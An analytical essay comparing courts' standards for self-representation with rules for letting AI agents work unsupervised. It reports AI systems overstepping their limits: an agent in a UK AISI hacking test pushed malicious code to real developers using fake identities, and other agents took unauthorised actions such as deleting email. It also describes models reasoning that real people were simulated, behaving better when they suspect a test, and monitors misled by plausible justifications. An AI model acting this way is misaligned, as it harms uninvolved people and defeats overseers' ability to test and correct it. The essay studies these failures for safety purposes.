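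None of these thresholds is a time horizon, but in 2024 an earlier version of Anthropic's policy included something close to one, a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On the curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 85% of two-hour tasks and 69% of eight-hour tasks. Whether this counts as being able to do them depends on the success rate required, which readers of the table of horizons have to choose for themselves.

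The newer thresholds concern AI's effect on a company's research, which outsiders can hardly measure. In November, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR considered the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, partly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. But METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

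Anthropic gave METR much more internal information for a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America summarised its finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

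The judge's decision in *Edwards* could be appealed, and the higher courts could read the psychiatric reports and Edwards' own motions. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. At Anthropic, the people who run the company decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The strongest response a capability threshold can trigger is a pause. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if their abilities outgrew its safety measures, regardless of what other companies did.

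In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment. Version 3 of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest measures are in the second group. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

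The argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from models that its rivals are building. But it applies to every company in the race, so if all of them accept it, none will stop first. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's change also leaves more to the judgement of its leaders. Under the 2023 policy, they had to decide whether their safeguards were adequate. To decide on a delay, they now also have to judge who is ahead in the race, which is harder for outsiders to check.

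### More ability, more safeguards

All three frameworks require more safeguards for a more capable model, whereas *Edwards* allows a more capable defendant more freedom. Both rules can be right because greater ability makes mistakes rarer but can also increase the worst possible harm.

Suppose the shop replaces its agent with a better one. The old agent proposed a destructive database change once in 1,000 attempts, and the new one does so once in 10,000. If a bad change costs £20,000 to repair, the expected cost per change falls from £20 to £2, which is a good reason to review fewer changes. But the new agent is also skilled enough to find weaknesses in the shop's security. If a criminal tricked it into using that skill, or if it pursued an aim nobody had given it, the loss might be £5 million. A one-in-a-million chance of such a loss per change would add £5 to the expected cost, more than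 the £2 from ordinary mistakes.

A defendant's competence has no such second effect. Being good at cross-examination makes a defendant less likely to be wrongly convicted, but no more dangerous to the people in the courtroom. A skilled defendant can break the *Faretta* rule against deliberately disrupting the trial as easily as a confused one, because the rule depends on conduct.

When the safeguard is a person who reviews the agent's work, the same improvement would be a reason both to remove the reviewer and to keep her. This apparent conflict between the two kinds of threshold is smaller in practice because the two risks need different protection. The shop could stop checking whether each database change is correct, but still deny the agent access to backups and payment systems and use a second model to watch for attempts to get around these limits. The engineer would spend her time on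 the few actions that could do serious harm.

### Unsupervised work inside the company

An AI company's own agents are a hard case for these frameworks, because a model can do a lot of research before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to build a human-supervised automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

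All three frameworks cover internal use in some form. OpenAI's covers important agents that only its own staff use. Google DeepMind reviews the safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how much access a model has and how heavily staff rely on it, so an unchanged model could cross the threshold if people used it differently.

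None of the three versions sets a separate test that an agent must pass before staff stop reviewing its work. Google DeepMind comes closest, with two exploratory levels for a model's ability to reason about its situation and act without being noticed. At the first level, the company could no longer rule out that a model without extra safeguards would seriously undermine human control, so it proposes automatically monitoring the model's reasoning. At the second, that monitoring would no longer be enough. A model that had reached only the first level would be fit to use only with a monitor, much as Edwards was fit for trial only with a lawyer.

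These levels concern only whether the model could evade control. A model too weak to deceive anyone would stay below both levels but could still ruin an experiment by misreading its instructions. In June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. A researcher who reads the work can quickly correct such a choice. If researchers gradually stop reading, as many Claude Code users stopped approving individual commands, their agents could move from supervised to unsupervised work without crossing any threshold in the three frameworks.

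## The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

In late July 2026, several AI agents working without supervision acted against real people who had nothing to do with their task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had done so.

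### The incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In each run, an agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous actions. Nobody reviewed the agents' actions before they took effect.

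In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted the code-sharing website GitHub, and looked for a project there that it could use to reach the machine. It submitted a malicious change to a project run by unrelated developers and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A member of the public tested some of the agent's code in isolation and warned that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

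AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. The maintainer had in effect become the agent's supervisor without agreeing to.

The testers' instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought this made an authorised solution "very difficult, if not impossible". Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI added that the mistake did not fully explain the conduct, because in some runs the agent went beyond its task even with correct instructions.

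Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the disabled classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but the five other models made no such attacks in their 44 runs. This doesn't show that they were better behaved, because some may have been less able to attack.

### AISI's replays

An agent on a long task can't keep its whole history in view, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays that used the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers removed wording that described real people as characters in the exercise, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the accounts were outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.

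The researchers let the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But adding clarifications did not reduce its attacks, and it continued in every run even with all 16.

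Adding an explicit order not to attack to the 16 clarifications worked much better, and Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. The model could stop, but usually did so only when the summary stated the conclusion as well as the facts. An operator can't prohibit every harmful shortcut in advance, and three failures in 25 would still be far too many for an agent that could harm strangers.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and actions.

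Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and the model treated this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use Claude. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they did not have the training data to check.

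As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although a second model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs. A correct answer at the start of a long task is therefore weak evidence about the agent's judgement several hours later.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic replayed the same run from several points, also without real internet access. Bot Mutiny gives these results for Mythos 5:

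| Where the replay began | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Nothing | It began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | It began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | It stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | The record now showed that the developers were real | It stopped in 5% |

Anthropic suggested that the attack had "momentum". This would help explain why clarifications made no difference in AISI's replays, which began after the model had started to target the maintainer. But Anthropic's early edit changed the model's reasoning, while its later edit changed the information about the developers, so their different effects may come from the kind of edit as well as the timing.

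If timing is the main reason, the best time to make an agent consider possible harm is before its first doubtful step. Souter made a similar point about standby counsel, who may take over only after the harm has occurred.

### Understanding and conduct

A judge can learn a lot about a defendant's understanding by asking questions, but understanding a situation and acting well in it are different abilities. A defendant can meet the *Dusky* standard and still be unable to conduct a trial. Routh answered Judge Cannon's questions well enough for her to let him represent himself, then ignored her warnings during his opening statement. Mythos 5 could have passed a similar interview. With enough clarifications, it usually answered correctly about harm and scope, but it attacked anyway.

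Anthropic had found signs of the same gap without relying on the model's answers. Its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to Anthropic, analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them.

The comparison with *Edwards* is limited because that case concerned a man whose illness might have left him unable to present a defence, whereas Mythos 5 was highly capable. It got past GitHub's sign-up checks and defended its code when people challenged it, and greater skill might have made the attack succeed. The latest models are also highly skilled. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range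 AISI had built.

The *Faretta* rule against deliberate disruption is a closer match because it concerns conduct. But a judge is in the courtroom and can enforce that rule immediately, whereas AISI's security team noticed the agent only when data left a testing system through Tor, an anonymity network.

A capability threshold based only on skill would therefore not show whether an agent is fit to work unsupervised. A company also needs evidence of what the agent does when the permitted method fails and a forbidden one is available.

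AISI collected evidence of this kind with 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also analysed the reasoning of agents that did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
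| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often if it were more skilled or had an easier target. If a company gave it permission because of its good record and then gave it better tools, that record might not last.

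A general assessment of conduct can also miss a weakness in a particular kind of work. Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but Mythos 5 attacked far more often in AISI's challenges. The gap may be smaller than it appears, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its history in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked if those runs had continued.

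### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's newer models started the attack much less often. Bot Mutiny reports that none of those in the company's replays, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so more than 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how to interpret this. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI thinks the models may have been cautious because they recognised a test.

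AISI's concern comes from the models' written reasoning in its simulated challenges. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that its conduct was being tested, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. The newer models may be better behaved as well as better at recognising tests, but AISI's results cannot separate the two explanations.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks the rules at a rate *u* when it does not suspect a test. Testers would then observe a rate of

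*u*(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 90% and the testers observe violations in 1% of runs, the rate in unsuspecting work is 10%.

A clean record is weaker evidence for the same reason. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and the model never suspected a test, the formula used for Utah's patients would give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such attempts. If it recognised 270 of the runs as tests, only the other 30 would be informative, and the bound would rise to 9.5%. If it recognised all 300, the testers could infer nothing from them about its conduct elsewhere.

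Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and a model's written reasoning may understate it, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for its effect.

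Suspicion can also make a model's conduct look worse than it would be in real work, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated while attacking them. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work.

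This is a risk for the shop too, because an agent that mistakes the live customer database for a practice copy may delete records it would otherwise leave alone. To test its agent's conduct, the shop could give it an ordinary job on a realistic copy of the database, block the permitted way of doing the job, and leave a colleague's password where the agent can find it. The test would be most informative if everything in it, including the earlier messages and the untidy data, looked like a normal working day.

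### Supervision after the incident

An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning may accept the same bad excuses that the agent accepted. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, an Anthropic monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem because it does not receive the agent's explanations.

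Anthropic said the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, would have flagged the July attack immediately. If so, the same underlying model could be fit for some work only when those safeguards are in place, which resembles the division in *Edwards*. But Anthropic was predicting how its own product would behave, and flagging an attack prevents harm only if it stops the attack in time.

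AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had restricted internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reassessed their design, and it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

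## Proposals to separate what an agent can do from what it may do

The AI companies' frameworks leave open when people may stop reviewing an agent's work, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 address this directly. In all of them, an agent that becomes more capable gets more freedom only if someone separately grants it.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. It distinguishes autonomy from the agent's capability and from its "agency", which depends on its tools. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

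Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request at every level, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports the user opens | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
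| 2. Collaborator | Reads reports while the user analyses data | The user can take over any part of the work |
| 3. Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which topics to explore | The user can give detailed feedback |
| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or needs approval | The user approves consequential actions and can choose which ones need it |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report alone | The user has an emergency off switch |

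At level 4, the user supervises only the actions that trigger a request. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential, and that users may approve requests without thinking. They also criticise company safety frameworks that treat an agent as less dangerous because it can't finish a risky task alone, since the risk is nearly the same if all the agent needs is one click from a user.

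"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with particular tools in a particular setting. An outside body, such as AISI or METR, would issue them. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent never exceeds the claimed level, and the certifier would run its own private tests. A new tool or setting would require a renewal. California, by contrast, lets self-driving car companies update their driving software under an existing permit.

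A level 3 certificate would show that the agent consults its user, but not that its work is good or how it would manage without the user. To test these, Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate.

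This test comes close to the question in *Edwards* because it compares the same agent with and without help, but it fits poorly with the rest of the framework. A capable agent designed to consult the user at every stage might still pass without help, and the evaluator would then class it as level 5. Because the test measures how much help the agent needs, its result would work better as an upper limit on the certified level. The success rate would also have to account for damage, since an agent can finish every task and still delete something important along the way.

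### ExxonMobil's two scales

The oil company ExxonMobil rates capability and permission separately. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe its method, published in July. The capability level limits how high the allowed level can go:

| Capability | Highest allowed level | What people do at that allowed level |
|---|---|---|
| C1: gives a result when called | A1 | Do the task and use the agent for small parts of it |
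| C2: reasons well enough to advise | A2 | Decide and act, with the agent's advice |
| C3: plans and uses tools to do a set task | A3 | Supervise the agent's actions |
| C4: turns a goal into steps and carries them out | A4 | Set goals and limits in advance |
| C5: runs a whole operation and adapts | A5 | Set policies |

Reviewers start by assigning the capability level. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk is acceptable at the highest level it permits. They consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

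One of the company's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", one agent locates the gaps, another reads the logs to find the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Because the system works out these steps from a general goal, the reviewers rated it C4, which made A4 possible. At A4 nobody would approve individual repairs, and a bad repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The company therefore runs the system at A3, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential repairs.

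Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by arguing that the repairs are reversible and that staff can check them against reliable records. But they also warn that a bad repair could lower data quality without anyone noticing, in which case no one would know to reverse it. A3 also lets an agent act without prior approval if people can undo the action or limit the damage, so some A3 systems would count as unsupervised in the sense used here.

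ExxonMobil's other example is an agent that helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 work, but the company allows it only to give advice (A2). Staff have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and if they choose equipment of the wrong size, they cannot undo the choice once the equipment is down a well.

A competent defendant may go without a lawyer under *Faretta* even when a mistake would have serious consequences. ExxonMobil's systems have no such right, so the company can limit them solely because the stakes are high.

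The capability scale describes what kind of work a system can do, not how reliably it does it. One C4 system could corrupt data once in 100 repairs and another once in 10,000, and the reviewers would have to find that difference in the risk assessment. Zheng and colleagues publish no error rates for either of their example systems. The examples show that a company can use the method, but give little evidence that it chose the right levels.

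### Promotion skill by skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent different permissions for different skills. The agent starts by observing people at work. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, where a person reviews every one. Later, its drafts take effect once a person approves them. At the top tier, it acts alone under continuous monitoring. The shop's agent might answer delivery questions alone but still need approval for every database change.

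The agent can enter the sandbox as soon as a person authorises it. Each later promotion depends on how often people correct its work. Let *ρ* be the share of outputs they correct in a batch of fixed size, and let *τ* be the highest acceptable share. The agent moves up after batch *n* if

*ρ*ₙ < *ρ*ₙ₋₃, *ρ*ₙ ≤ *τ*, *Q* = 1 and *H* = 1.

The correction rate must therefore be lower than it was three batches earlier, and low enough in absolute terms. *Q* is 1 if enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, or if the organisation has no validated check. *H* is 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation, so the agent can't promote itself.

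Suppose the shop's agent merges duplicate customer records, and the engineer approves each merge. The shop uses batches of 50, has no automatic check and sets *τ* at 5%. These are invented results:

| Batch | Merges the engineer corrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 6 | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% |

After the fourth batch, 4% is below both 18% and 5%. If the manager signs the authorisation, the agent may merge records alone.

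That is little evidence. Even if the engineer noticed every mistake, two mistakes in 50 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 12%, by the same 95% standard used for Utah's patients. The formula also counts a misspelt street name and the loss of a customer's whole history as one correction each.

The engineer may not have noticed every mistake. If the agent made nine mistakes in every batch and she gradually stopped reading, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done, the table would look the same. To guard against this, Weber and Taneja want organisations to monitor reviewers' attention and recommend occasionally planting errors, but the formula includes neither measure. The shop could account for missed mistakes by dividing the correction rate by the share of planted errors the engineer catches. If she caught half of them, a 4% correction rate would suggest an error rate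 of about 8%, and the agent would stay at its current level.

The formula would also block the promotion of an agent that never needed a correction, because zero is not less than zero. This is probably an oversight, and a shop could fix it by also promoting agents that stay below the limit for several batches in a row.

The system moves a skill down without a human decision if the correction rate rises above a set level or if requests become too unlike those the agent has handled before. To move up again, the agent has to meet all the conditions and get a new authorisation. Making permission easier to lose than to gain is sensible when a wrong demotion takes up some of the engineer's time and a wrong promotion could result in the shop losing its customer records.

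Once the agent works alone, though, people step in only for exceptions, so they may make fewer corrections even if it makes more mistakes. Automatic demotion then depends on the system's measure of unfamiliar requests and any automatic quality check. The shop could keep the correction rate meaningful by having someone review a random sample, as Utah plans to do with its AI prescriptions.

Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one AI model writing answers and another scoring them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they gave the system guidance based on a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and recovered when the system switched to another way of producing answers. This suggests that automatic scoring can detect a change in the work, but no person checked whether the scores were right. The pilot also did not test promotion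 or demotion.

### When the evidence stops applying

An agent can become unfit to work alone without changing or making a mistake. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes that a control system keep recalculating an agent's permission as conditions change. Its example is a trading agent that passed its tests in normal markets but was never tested in a severe disruption. During such a disruption, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only give recommendations. The agent could later regain its permission, but never beyond a ceiling that a person had set.

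An agent's permission might also shrink between an approval and the action. Suppose the system approves an order and queues it, then lowers the agent's limit before anyone submits the order. In Shajari's design, each change in permission gets a new number. If the order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, a gateway rejects the order, and the agent needs a new approval.

The *Dusky* standard also requires *present* ability, but a court reassesses a defendant only when someone raises a doubt. Continuous reassessment might have helped during San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo's cars ran the same software as the day before but had to wait much longer for remote help. A rule that took cars off the road as waiting times rose could have reduced the fleet hours before Waymo suspended the service.

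Someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and the system would have needed to measure the waiting time. Shajari acknowledges that writing a requirement into the system protects nobody if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it. Also, the prototype has controlled only simulated trades.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The four proposals differ as follows:

| | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Weber and Taneja | Shajari |
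|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | An outside certifier | The company's reviewers | A person, once the agent meets the criteria | A control system, within limits people set |
| Main evidence | The developer's case and the certifier's tests | Capability and risk assessments | How often people correct the agent | Any evidence that applies to current conditions |
| What a permission covers | An agent in one setting | A system in one use | One skill | Particular actions, amounts and resources |
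| How the agent loses it | Its tools or setting change | Reviewers lower the level | Automatically, after too many corrections or unfamiliar requests | Automatically, when the evidence no longer applies |
| Tried so far | No | Two working systems | Output quality only | Simulated trading |

Only Feng and colleagues give the decision to someone outside the organisation that builds or uses the agent. An outside certifier has less reason to grant permission just to save staff time, but knows less about the shop's database than the engineer does. Skill-by-skill permission makes better use of the engineer's knowledge and avoids treating good answers about deliveries as evidence about deleting records. But it divides the evidence among many skills, so the agent may take months to complete enough of the rarer tasks.

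In interim guidance published on August 20, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to decide how much independence an agent needs before choosing its controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). ExxonMobil's reviewers instead start with the most freedom the system's capability permits and reduce it if the risk is too high. They might let a capable agent make low-risk changes alone, whereas an organisation following the NCSC would first ask whether anyone benefits from the agent working alone.

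The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective, as Turner reported in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Under this advice, what an agent may do depends partly on whether anyone is available to supervise it. The NCSC wants named people to be responsible for the agent and able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access. It plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. In May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), with the NCSC and other partners, had published stricter guidance that told organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

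### How often agents exceed their authority

Setting a level has little effect if the agent doesn't keep to it. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University measured how often agents exceed the authority their users have given them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* uses 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases, which were collected from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority if it posts on the forum from the user's account.

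For each task, the researchers specified what counted as finishing it and which actions the user had not authorised. The agent could finish without any of these actions, but the researchers did not block them, so staying within the limits depended on the agent's understanding of its instructions. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal to go beyond what was authorised. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. Another AI model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with its verdicts on unauthorised actions in 97.

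Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program, and 26.6% for the worst.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall to the rate of unauthorised actions (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Success at the task also made almost no difference, as 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which the agent finished included an unauthorised action. This is a problem for the formula in *The Digital Apprentice*, because a reviewer who sees only the correct diagnosis has nothing to correct and may never learn about the forum post.

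In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted instructions to mislead them, so malicious instructions were not the main cause. Agents would still overstep often even if a filter removed every planted instruction.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. It could be too low even for these tasks, because the judge counted only the unauthorised actions listed in advance. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the study does not show what happens when an agent works for hours.

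Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, program, effort and subject of the task. Asking may have helped, because the simulated user refused improper proposals. But agents may also have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to notice, so requiring agents to ask might not reduce the rate by as much.

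### Permissions written only into instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. It had followed this procedure for weeks on a test inbox, but it began deleting messages from her real one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction when it compressed its history. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

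Yue had made herself what Feng and colleagues call an approver. But only a sentence in the agent's instructions held it to that level of autonomy, and its access to her account let it delete anything there. With read-only access to her mail, it could still have made suggestions but could not have deleted anything.

The NCSC recommends repeating critical instructions during long tasks, which might have helped Yue, but it also warns, "do not rely on prompting alone". In AISI's replays, an explicit order not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5, but less reliably than removing the agent's access to the outside accounts would have.

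Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that an agent that works with less human correction should usually have narrower powers. An agent with read-only access might safely monitor new laws all day without anyone approving its steps. For work that changes records, they suggest "write staging", in which the agent creates a pending entry that a person can amend before it becomes official. They also point out that approval does not make an action reversible, so a payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

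The shop could apply this by giving its agent a database account that can propose deletions but not carry them out, and by storing the backups where the agent can't reach them. The manager would promote or demote the agent by changing the account's rights as well as the agent's instructions, so a demotion would take effect even if the agent forgot or ignored the new instructions.

Some limits are hard to enforce this way. A database account can prevent an agent from deleting addresses, but an agent allowed to correct addresses can still change the wrong customer's. An agent allowed to email customers can promise a refund the shop never agreed to. The shop would need a person or a classifier to check those emails before they go out, and would have to measure how many bad promises the checks catch.

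## Who takes over when an AI system is not fit to act alone

A company that reduces an agent's permissions still has to decide who will do the work the agent may no longer do alone. This was easy for the trial judge in *Edwards* because a lawyer was already in the courtroom. The people and programs that might take over from an AI system lack much of what a lawyer has. A critic could go further and object that the comparison with AI fails at the most important point, because a court can give an unfit defendant a lawyer but nobody comparable is ready to take over from an AI system. However, courts can't find lawyers as reliably as this objection implies, and a company can also choose not to use the AI system at all.

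### What a court can supply

Florida charged Clarence Gideon with breaking into a poolroom. He asked for a lawyer, and the judge refused because state law let him appoint one only in death penalty cases. Gideon defended himself and lost. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must provide a lawyer for a defendant who faces a serious charge and cannot afford one. Justice Hugo Black wrote that lawyers in criminal courts are "necessities, not luxuries". Florida tried Gideon again before the same judge. This time he had an appointed lawyer, and the jury acquitted him, according to the website Oyez Oyez Oh Yay.

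The state licenses lawyers and can discipline them. An appointed lawyer owes loyalty to the defendant, even though the state pays. A lawyer who joins a case late can ask the judge for time to prepare, though the judge may refuse. Courts also take divided loyalty seriously. A defendant who complains after the trial that his lawyer had a conflict of interest must prove that the conflict was real and harmed the lawyer's work. According to BARBRI's *Criminal Procedure Quick Tip*, that is easier than proving that a better lawyer would probably have changed the result.

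Judges have appointed lawyers who did not want the case. WRVO (2023) broadcast a recording from Oregon in which a lawyer warned that representing one person might harm another. Judge Hart replied, "you're qualified. You've been appointed." The lawyer's firm appealed to the state's supreme court.

The law guarantees defendants a lawyer but doesn't guarantee that the lawyer will be good. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a convicted defendant who blames his lawyer must show that the lawyer fell below professional standards and that there is a reasonable probability this affected the outcome, as the Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual explains in *Chapter 12 Ineffective Assistance of Counsel* (2025). If a lawyer never interviews an important witness but the other evidence is overwhelming, the conviction will probably stand. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the test was too permissive,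 according to doc.surf's *Ineffective assistance of counsel*.

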